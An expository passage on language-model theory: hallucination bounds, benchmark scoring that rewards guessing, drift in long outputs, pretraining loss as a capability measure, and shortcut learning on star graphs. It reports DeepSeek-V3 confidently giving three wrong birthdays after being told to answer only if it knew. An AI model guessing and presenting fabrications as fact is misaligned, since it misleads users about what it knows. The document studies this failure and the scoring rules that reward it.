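Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a theorem about arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. Their example is a post reporting that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that each document contains at most one such statement and that every statement in the training data is true. They also assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true.

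The theorem concerns calibrated models. Here, a model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$, the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source.

A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can estimate how often new text will contain a fact that the training data lack. It uses the share of training statements that occur exactly once. This works because if we remove one document at random from the training set and treat it as new, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the set is exactly that share.

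Suppose the share is 20%. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen, as the source does. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. So nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{rate of invented facts} \;\ge\; \hat m - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of true statements}}{\text{number of false ones}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

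where $\hat m$ is the share of training statements that occur once and $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a million false statements for every true one and $\hat m = 0.2$, a perfectly calibrated model invents facts at least 19% of the time.

The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how much the model has never seen. The model may have memorised all of them and so get them right.

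The bound doesn't constrain the reciting model because that model is badly calibrated, giving zero probability to statements that make up 20% of new text. The model at the source entropy is perfectly calibrated, but the theorem covers only what a training procedure can learn from the data, and almost certainly no procedure could find that model.

### Why training produces calibration

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimising cross-entropy tends to produce calibration, at least in a weak form. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply all those probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything again adds up to 1. The slope of the expected loss $\mathcal L$ at $s = 1$ is

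$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = q(A) - p(A)$$

where $q(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $A$ and $p(A)$ is the share of the source's text that does. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss. A model that has finished training, and is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment, should therefore have a difference close to zero.

Kalai and colleagues also extend the theorem to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". For birthdays, the original bound is usually uninformative at 99% confidence, because each true date has only 364 false alternatives, which makes the bound's third term 0.82. The new version does not have this problem. If a training set contains 100 million birthday statements and 20% of them are about people mentioned only once, a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also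 prove that some calibrated model errs at most slightly more than 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact.

Their most general result covers errors of every kind. It uses a test of telling valid texts from errors, in which half the items are valid texts from the source and half are random errors. Any language model can do this by accepting texts whose probability under the model is above a threshold. If the model is calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid texts, its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on the test.

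Anything that makes valid text hard to recognise, such as missing facts or a weak model, therefore also causes errors in writing. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it can't use the subject of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to begin with "She" or "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time.

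### Objections to the theorem

Invented facts are avoidable according to both papers, although the title of the 2023 paper suggests otherwise. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything, but it would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that invented facts are inevitable only for base models.

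A model that gives up calibration can still write false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model writes a statement outside its training data. Under the same basic assumptions about facts, they prove that any model with innovation, calibrated or not, very probably gives some probability to false statements. The rate depends on the amount of innovation, and a larger training set alone does not remove the problem. A model can avoid it only by writing nothing but statements it has seen in training.

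In these theorems, a "fact" is any statement the source could produce. Das and Srivastava note that a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

The assumption that training data give no clue about unseen facts is also too strong for much of human knowledge. For example, someone who has eaten at the same café every Tuesday for a year probably ate there last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala allow for some of this regularity, but their bound weakens as the facts become more predictable.

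The theorem also doesn't explain some of the best-known fabrications, such as the nonexistent articles that language models have often cited. Most real articles are mentioned in many places, so few of them should be missing from a large training set. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about such facts, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which is plausible because an 8-billion-parameter model can hold less than a thousandth of the information in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

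### Why models still guess after post-training

Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and it also makes models less calibrated. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, but the model was clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Models also still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

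"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' guessing to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who select models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

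Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects to score

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for answering, which is positive only if $c$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

A proof and the survey of benchmarks support this argument about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring rules to see how much less they would guess.

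### How small errors add up

Invented facts can appear in a single sentence, but small errors in a model's predictions also add up over a longer text. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token is small compared with a loss of about 2 nats, but it adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Suppose, for example, that the source tosses a fair coin and the model gives heads a probability of 0.57. The KL divergence is 0.01 nats per toss, and a single toss is almost no evidence of whether the source or the model produced it. But in 1,000 tosses the source averages 500 heads and the model 570. An observer who attributed every sequence with more than 535 heads to the model, and the rest to the source, would be right about 99% of the time.

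Text can be easy to identify without being bad, since a sequence with 570 heads is not nonsense. If the divergence for the whole text is $K$ nats, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, guarantees that the probability of any kind of text is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ higher in the model's output than in the source. To guarantee in this way that derailed texts are at most 10 percentage points more common, $K$ must be no more than 0.02, which is 0.00002 nats per token for texts of 1,000 tokens.

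Real models are far from the lowest possible loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that unlimited scale could still lower the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model's loss by 0.16 nats per token, or 160 nats over 1,000 tokens. With a gap that large, the inequality guarantees nothing, and only experiments can show how good the model's text is.

### Do errors compound exponentially?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is

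$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only about 1 in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the answer and that errors can't be repaired. Suppose instead that at each token, an answer that is on track has a 0.1% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has a 1% chance of recovering. The probability that the answer is off track then levels off at about 9% as it gets longer. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes is in this second situation, at least for some errors.

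Writing one token at a time doesn't make $e$ positive either. Kalai and Vempala stress that any probability distribution over documents, including one that contains only flawless documents, can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. Training on tokens also has the same goal as training on whole documents, since the token losses add up to the document's loss. A model whose loss equals the source entropy would not get worse as its text got longer. Kalai and Vempala allow that the token-by-token approach may hurt transformers because their computation is limited.

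LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on how often real models go wrong and how well they recover, which researchers have to measure.

### Drift in long outputs

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured drift by comparing two quantities. One is a model's average loss on human text. The other is its entropy, which is the average loss it would have on text it had written itself:

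$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[-\ln q(y)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[-\ln q(y)\big]$$

If a model matched its source, $p$ and $q$ would be the same, so its entropy would equal its loss. When the entropy is higher than the loss, the model is less certain how its own text continues than how human text does, and its writing tends to be incoherent. When the entropy is lower, its writing tends to be repetitive.

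The experiments used base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a 128-token opening of a Wikipedia article, short story or solution to a programming problem, and continued it in samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but the entropy per token kept rising in the models' own text.

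An earlier result by Braverman and colleagues allows for a rise of this kind. If a model has a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ per token, its entropy at token $t$ can differ from the loss by at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. At 0.01 nats per token, that is 0.11 nats at the first token and about 3.2 at the thousandth. The limit grows with the square root of the length, much more slowly than exponentially. But it applies to the model's uncertainty, not its chance of being correct, so it doesn't refute LeCun's formula.

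On prose, larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and loss as model size grew. For the two kinds of prose the exponent was about −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the gap would halve.

Their explanation returns to things seen only once. Imagine a very simple model that learns how often each token occurs in $m$ tokens of training data. When it writes, it does well until it happens to produce a token that it saw only once. It has no idea how to continue from there, so it derails and never recovers. The chance of this at each step is the share of training tokens that occur exactly once, the same quantity that sets the rate of invented facts. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, that share shrinks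 in proportion to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For English prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the predicted exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly help, because they keep bringing in new rare words. For the code dataset, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.33. Both predictions are near the measured values, but with only three datasets the agreement could be a coincidence.

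The simple model behaves exactly as LeCun's argument assumes, with a fixed chance of an error that can't be corrected. It also predicts the trend in real base models, which gives the argument some support where programs sample directly from a model's probabilities.

In practice, most programs truncate the probabilities, for example by keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the total. This prevents most derailments but makes the text less varied. It also raises the loss, since a human text that contains a discarded token would have a probability of zero. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. Scharringhausen's *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found less entropy per word in chatbots' essays than in human English, though its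 crude method gave some impossible negative values.

Hyperfitting is an extreme case of the same trade-off: it makes long texts more stable but greatly raises the loss on new ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it is likely to be, which lowers the entropy to match the loss without raising the loss. It requires a second model to predict that uncertainty accurately, which they consider impractical to build.

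## Whether lower loss means a more capable model

OpenAI's models have gained new abilities as their loss on unseen text has fallen, and the company's chief scientist proposes treating that loss as a general measure of intelligence. This loss is a good guide to ability among base models built in the same way. But post-training can make a model far more capable without changing its base model's loss, and a model with a lower loss can still give more wrong answers than one with a higher loss.

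### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI had tracked its held-out loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level of loss on the company's code, as reported in German by KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Abilities |
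|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

These small differences add up over a text. A loss of 0.99 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the actual next token, and a loss of 0.76 to a probability of 0.47. A 100-token passage is therefore about 10 billion times as probable under the model with the lower loss.

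Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top of any benchmark, whereas loss has remained informative for years. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. The post predicts more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss kept falling at its 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's admission that nobody knows what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

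The evidence is a correlation across 13 models from one company, and Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The change of tokeniser during this period may have hidden some progress.

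*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four weaknesses of pretraining loss as a measure, all of which Pachocki acknowledges in his post. Companies' figures are hard to compare, the loss doesn't indicate what a model can do on any particular task, it doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

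### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan was also first author on the 2020 scaling study, whose formula has no constant term.

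Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to an unreleased model from November 2026. The unreleased model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's strongest released model, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This fits Pachocki's claim, but other pairs of models don't. The Japanese report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists Kaplan's examples.

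| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which places models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. A model should do well on benchmarks below its level and badly on those far above it, so researchers can estimate its level without running every benchmark.

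GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so they probably share a base model. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and its index is 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so loss alone doesn't determine ability. GPT-4.5 had no training in reasoning comparable to o3's, so its better base model may still have helped. GPT-4o is a closer match because it also answers without a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score is 10 points higher. Better pretraining probably explains part of that gain, although GPT-4.5 also came out later and may have had better post-training.

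### Why the two companies' losses can't be compared

Each company tests its models on its own code, and the two test sets have different source entropies, so a loss of 0.8 could be close to the minimum on one and far above it on the other.

The companies also use different tokenisers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per byte would correct for this but would not make the two sets of code equally predictable.

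Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves, not their heights. Steepness can also mislead, because if one tokeniser cuts the same text into twice as many tokens, the same improvement in prediction produces half the fall in loss per token. It is safer to compare the dates at which the curves bend.

Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily build a shared test set. They worry more that a company could make its model's loss artificially high. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter "Z" could be very capable but would have infinite loss on any text that contains the letter. A company could also change its tokeniser or train for a different goal, such as predicting several tokens at once. It would then be unclear whether a high loss meant a weak model.

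### How post-training adds ability without lowering the loss

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and developers adjust its weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits this training with the dramatic improvement of o1, o3 and GPT-5 at hard mathematics and longer tasks such as software engineering.

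None of this can change the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published, because those are the base models' losses. Testing the models again after post-training wouldn't capture the gain either, because they would have to predict each token immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, however much it improves the answers.

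Large gains in ability can also come from very small changes in a model's probabilities. Suppose a base model solves a certain mathematical problem in 2% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 70%. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the success rates before and after. The smallest KL divergence between the new and old distributions over answers that allows this change is

$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.02} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.98} \approx 2.1 \text{ nats}$$

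For a 1,000-token answer, the minimum change is only about 0.002 nats per token. Training usually changes the model more than this, but it can make a rare success common largely by shifting probability at a few decisive points, such as where the model could start checking its work.

The example also suggests why pretraining still matters. If the base model solved the problem once in a billion attempts, reinforcement learning would almost never have a success to reinforce. Better base models could therefore make further post-training possible, and Raschka calls pretraining the foundation for later progress through reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how good the base model has to be, but Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing ones are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

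Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration began in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was falling by only 0.022 a year at the time, so capabilities can improve quickly while loss barely falls.

### An estimate from open models

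Anyone can measure the loss of a model whose weights are public, so outsiders can test how much ability changes at a fixed loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a linear formula:

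$$\text{capability index} = \beta_0 - \beta_1 \times \text{loss} + 6.9 \times \text{release date in years}$$

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the index. A model should score 6.9 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by about 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%).

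For these open models, at least, the estimate barely depended on whether the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous collection. This bears on the philosopher Toby Ord's criticism of OpenAI's curve, which is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall without a similar improvement elsewhere.

The estimate is based on few models, and it uses release date as a proxy for everything that improved besides the base model's loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models. It might also change if companies agreed to stop lowering the loss, since they would then put more effort into other improvements.

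### Loss and scores on particular tasks

An index that averages over many tasks can hide sudden changes on single tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same collection of text and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had seen, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one.

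On some tests, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to rise. The thresholds remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with smoother measures, so they weren't just a result of marking answers right or wrong.

This supports Pachocki's view that lower loss can bring abilities that weaker models show no sign of. But the models all had the same training text, tokeniser and architecture. The 2.2 threshold doesn't correspond to a value on OpenAI's scale, and it could be different with another training mix.

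In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to explain why scores are hard to predict from loss. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but the model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong answers listed.

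For example, suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the most probable wrong answer 0.05, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two answers 0.30 and 0.40. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.20 nats instead of 2.30, but it gets the question wrong. Predicting the larger model's score would require knowing how the probability of each wrong answer changes as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in turning probabilities into accuracy weakened the link with scale.

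A December 2025 study from Apple is more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the computing power $C$ used in training. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, a simple power law described the results:

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) \approx \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

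If ten times as much compute halved the negative logarithm of accuracy, an accuracy of 50% would rise to 71%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 84%. The study tested the method on models with up to 17 billion parameters. The method extrapolated better than the usual approach of predicting the loss and then converting it to accuracy, because the errors in those two steps compound.

So accuracy over a whole benchmark can improve smoothly even if answers to single questions flip unpredictably. But the power law, like Du's thresholds, holds for a given way of building models, and it doesn't include the gains from post-training.

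### When the less accurate model has the lower loss

Loss also depends on a model's confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, $c$. If it is right a share $a$ of the time, its average loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident. Its loss is 0.50 nats. A second model is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident. Its loss is higher, at 0.70 nats, even though it is more accurate.

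Setting the two losses equal gives the accuracy that the more confident model would need:

$$a^{\ast} = \frac{-\ln(1-c) - L_0}{\ln c - \ln(1-c)}$$

where $L_0$ is the first model's loss. With 99% confidence, the second model would have to be right 89.3% of the time to draw level. With 99.9% confidence, it would need 92.8%.

The second model has the higher loss because it is miscalibrated. If the developers raised its temperature until it was 85% confident, its loss would fall to 0.42, below the first model's. When both models are calibrated in this simple setting, the more accurate one always has the lower loss.

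Veličković and colleagues also looked for such cases in practice. They saved many versions of a language model as it learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Choosing among them by perplexity went wrong mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

### Errors that disappear in the average

A loss close to zero on a text doesn't guarantee that every prediction in it is right. Veličković and colleagues prove this for the task of copying a string of bits. The model reads the string and a stop symbol, then has to write the string out again by greedy decoding.

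Suppose a transformer can copy a string of zeros of any length, always giving the next zero a probability of at least 0.999. Now change the last zero of a very long string to a one.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues about transformers with common kinds of position encoding. As a string gets longer, changing a vanishing fraction of its symbols has less and less effect on the model's output. For a long enough string, the model therefore still assigns high probability to a zero at the end, even though the change has made the correct bit a one.

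The mistake barely changes the average loss. If the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives the correct final bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. The average loss is about 0.0017 nats per bit on the string the model copies wrongly and 0.0010 on the one it copies correctly. The difference approaches zero as the strings get longer.

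The general theorem says that if a model can copy every opening section of an infinite string with the required confidence, however long the section, it must get other long strings wrong that differ very little from those sections. Training doesn't easily correct these mistakes, because the gradient of the average loss also shrinks towards zero if the model copies the original string perfectly.

No real model copies strings of unlimited length, so Veličković and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens at practical lengths. They compared strings of 0s with strings that ended in a 1, using a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. As the strings grew, the models' predictions for the two became more alike, the probability of the correct final 1 fell sharply, and the losses converged. Gemma's results were noisier,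 partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that most of this effect comes from averaging, so a measure that covered only the tokens that depend on distant context would hide fewer errors. Ordinary loss is most likely to hide a serious error in long texts where one token can ruin the result. In a computer program of 10,000 tokens, one wrong token can stop the program from running while the other 9,999 keep the average loss low.

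### The last sliver of loss

An important ability, such as naming the culprit in a detective novel, may barely lower the average loss. One suggestion is therefore that the most valuable abilities come with the last small reductions in loss before it reaches the source entropy. KIberblick reports a related point from Pachocki, that small improvements in loss would correspond to large jumps in capability near the lower bound, whose value is unknown.

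Spelling, grammar and common phrases help at almost every token, so models learn them early in training, and they account for most of the fall in loss. Following a long proof or finding a subtle bug helps at far fewer tokens. If an ability matters at one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss there by 3 nats, it lowers the average loss by 0.00003 nats. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, could therefore come from more than 2,000 such abilities.

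Nobody knows the source entropy of OpenAI's code, which determines how close its models are to the last small reductions in loss. The table compares three invented values for that entropy.

| Assumed source entropy | Excess loss of GPT-3.5 | Excess loss at 0.76 | Share of that excess removed by reaching 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 15% |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 64% |

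Under the first assumption, the models that solved open mathematical problems were still far from perfect prediction, so they gained their abilities well before the final small reductions in loss. Under the third, most of the remaining improvement would come within months at the 2026 rate. Estimates of the entropy of English can't show which assumption is right, because they differ widely and are for other text.

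Excess loss reflects everything a model has failed to learn, including the exact frequencies of surnames and the contents of encrypted files. An ability can have little effect on the loss because it is rarely needed, but many rare regularities aren't worth knowing.

Models can also gain valuable abilities without eliminating the last of their loss. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss. Among the open models in Ivanov's sample, capability at a fixed loss rose each year by about half as much as the capability of the best of them did.

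A weaker version of the suggestion, that each further drop in loss of, say, 0.01 adds more ability than the one before, is easier to test. Ivanov's data show no clear sign of this, because they already fit a straight line well, and on a straight line equal drops in loss add the same number of points on the index. This is weak evidence, since the models' losses may all be far above the source entropy. Equal gains on the index also aren't necessarily equally important, since ten points near the top could separate a model that can solve exercises from one that can prove new theorems.

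## Whether the training loss settles behaviour on new kinds of input

The training loss does not settle how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, because many different models can have the same loss, even the lowest possible one, and still respond differently to such inputs. The model that training produces depends on the architecture, the training method and details of the data that barely affect the loss. This matters for the claim that advanced AI systems would probably acquire unintended goals, and for the common descriptions of language models as mere predictors and as lookup tables.

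### Several rules that fit the same data

Suppose a model learns from lines such as "3 2 1 → 1 2 3" and "9 7 4 → 4 7 9". The digits on the left are always in descending order, and the loss covers only the digits after the arrow. At least three rules predict those digits perfectly.

| Rule | 9 7 4 (in the training data) | 8 6 1 (new, descending) | 2 9 5 (new, not descending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the digits | 4 7 9 | 1 6 8 | 5 9 2 |
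| Sort the digits from low to high | 4 7 9 | 1 6 8 | 2 5 9 |
| Look up the line, and copy the input if it is missing | 4 7 9 | 8 6 1 | 2 9 5 |

The third rule fails a test on new descending lines, but the test can't distinguish reversing from sorting, because those two rules agree on every line the source can produce. Both have zero expected loss as well as zero training loss.

Of the 1,000 possible three-digit inputs, 120 are strictly descending. A rule that gets those 120 right can give any of 1,000 answers to each of the other 880 inputs, so $1000^{880}$, or $10^{2640}$, rules have zero expected loss.

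Ordinary text is far more varied than these lines, so it rules out more of the ways a model could behave. But people can always give a model inputs that the source of its training text rarely or never contained. In the simplified network described earlier, gradient descent picked out one of infinitely many solutions with the same limiting loss. For real networks, researchers mostly have to find out by experiment which solution training reaches.

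### A shortcut through a star

A star-shaped graph has a start node in the centre and several separate paths leading outwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which a model receives a shuffled list of such a graph's connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one path. The model then has to write out the nodes from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because every later node has just one way onward.

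Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct previous node at each step, so it can predict the next one by finding the previous node in the list and copying the node connected to it, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut doesn't help with the first step, which the model could find by tracing the path backwards from the goal, since only one path leads back.

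The researchers trained several models on 200,000 examples until training accuracy was perfect. On new graphs of the same size and shape, the models chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end. The models had learned the shortcut and had presumably memorised the first steps of the training examples.

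The average loss would understate this failure. A model that had learned only the shortcut and gave the five possible first steps equal probability would have a loss of 1.61 nats on the first step and almost none on the rest. The loss would average about 0.3 nats per node over a five-node path, even though four in five answers would be wrong.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that once the model can predict the later nodes with the shortcut, training on those nodes no longer helps it learn to search backwards. It has to learn the whole procedure from the first node, and a partly correct procedure usually gives an answer no better than a guess. If the procedure had five steps with ten candidate operations each, there would be 100,000 combinations and no signal of partial progress. When the researchers had the models write the path from goal to start, even models trained from scratch learned to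 do so. The networks could therefore represent the solution, but training on the usual order of the answer kept them from finding it.

### How much the failure depends on the task

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated new graphs throughout training, so that small models couldn't improve by memorising examples. The standard task remained unlearnable even on graphs of nine nodes. But several small changes made it learnable with next-token training:

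- hiding or replacing some of the previous nodes on the path;
- asking about a random node on the path instead of always the last one;
- mixing paths of different lengths;
- training on branching trees and testing on stars.

Some of these changes left the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that the changes worked because each lets the model practise part of the backward search separately. None kept working as the graphs grew. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is too fragile to support general claims about next-token prediction and planning.

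Changing what the model has to predict also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used star graphs with two paths of five nodes each. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Models that also learned to predict the token after next reached 100% with 500,000 examples. All the models wrote one token at a time at test time, so the difference came from training.

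Huang and colleagues then used trees that branch at every step, where the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training now improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a logic task that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when models predicted seven tokens ahead. The gain on an arithmetic puzzle was much smaller, from 60% to 65%.

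In a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra target provably gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it.

Predicting several tokens is not always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict four tokens at once failed on star graphs with five paths of length five. Only a model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear had perfect test accuracy.

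### Grokking

Longer training didn't help in the star experiments, where Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the training data. In other tasks, longer training does help, through a late improvement called grokking.

In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on half of all the division problems modulo 97. The networks got nearly all the training problems right within about 1,000 steps, but they needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

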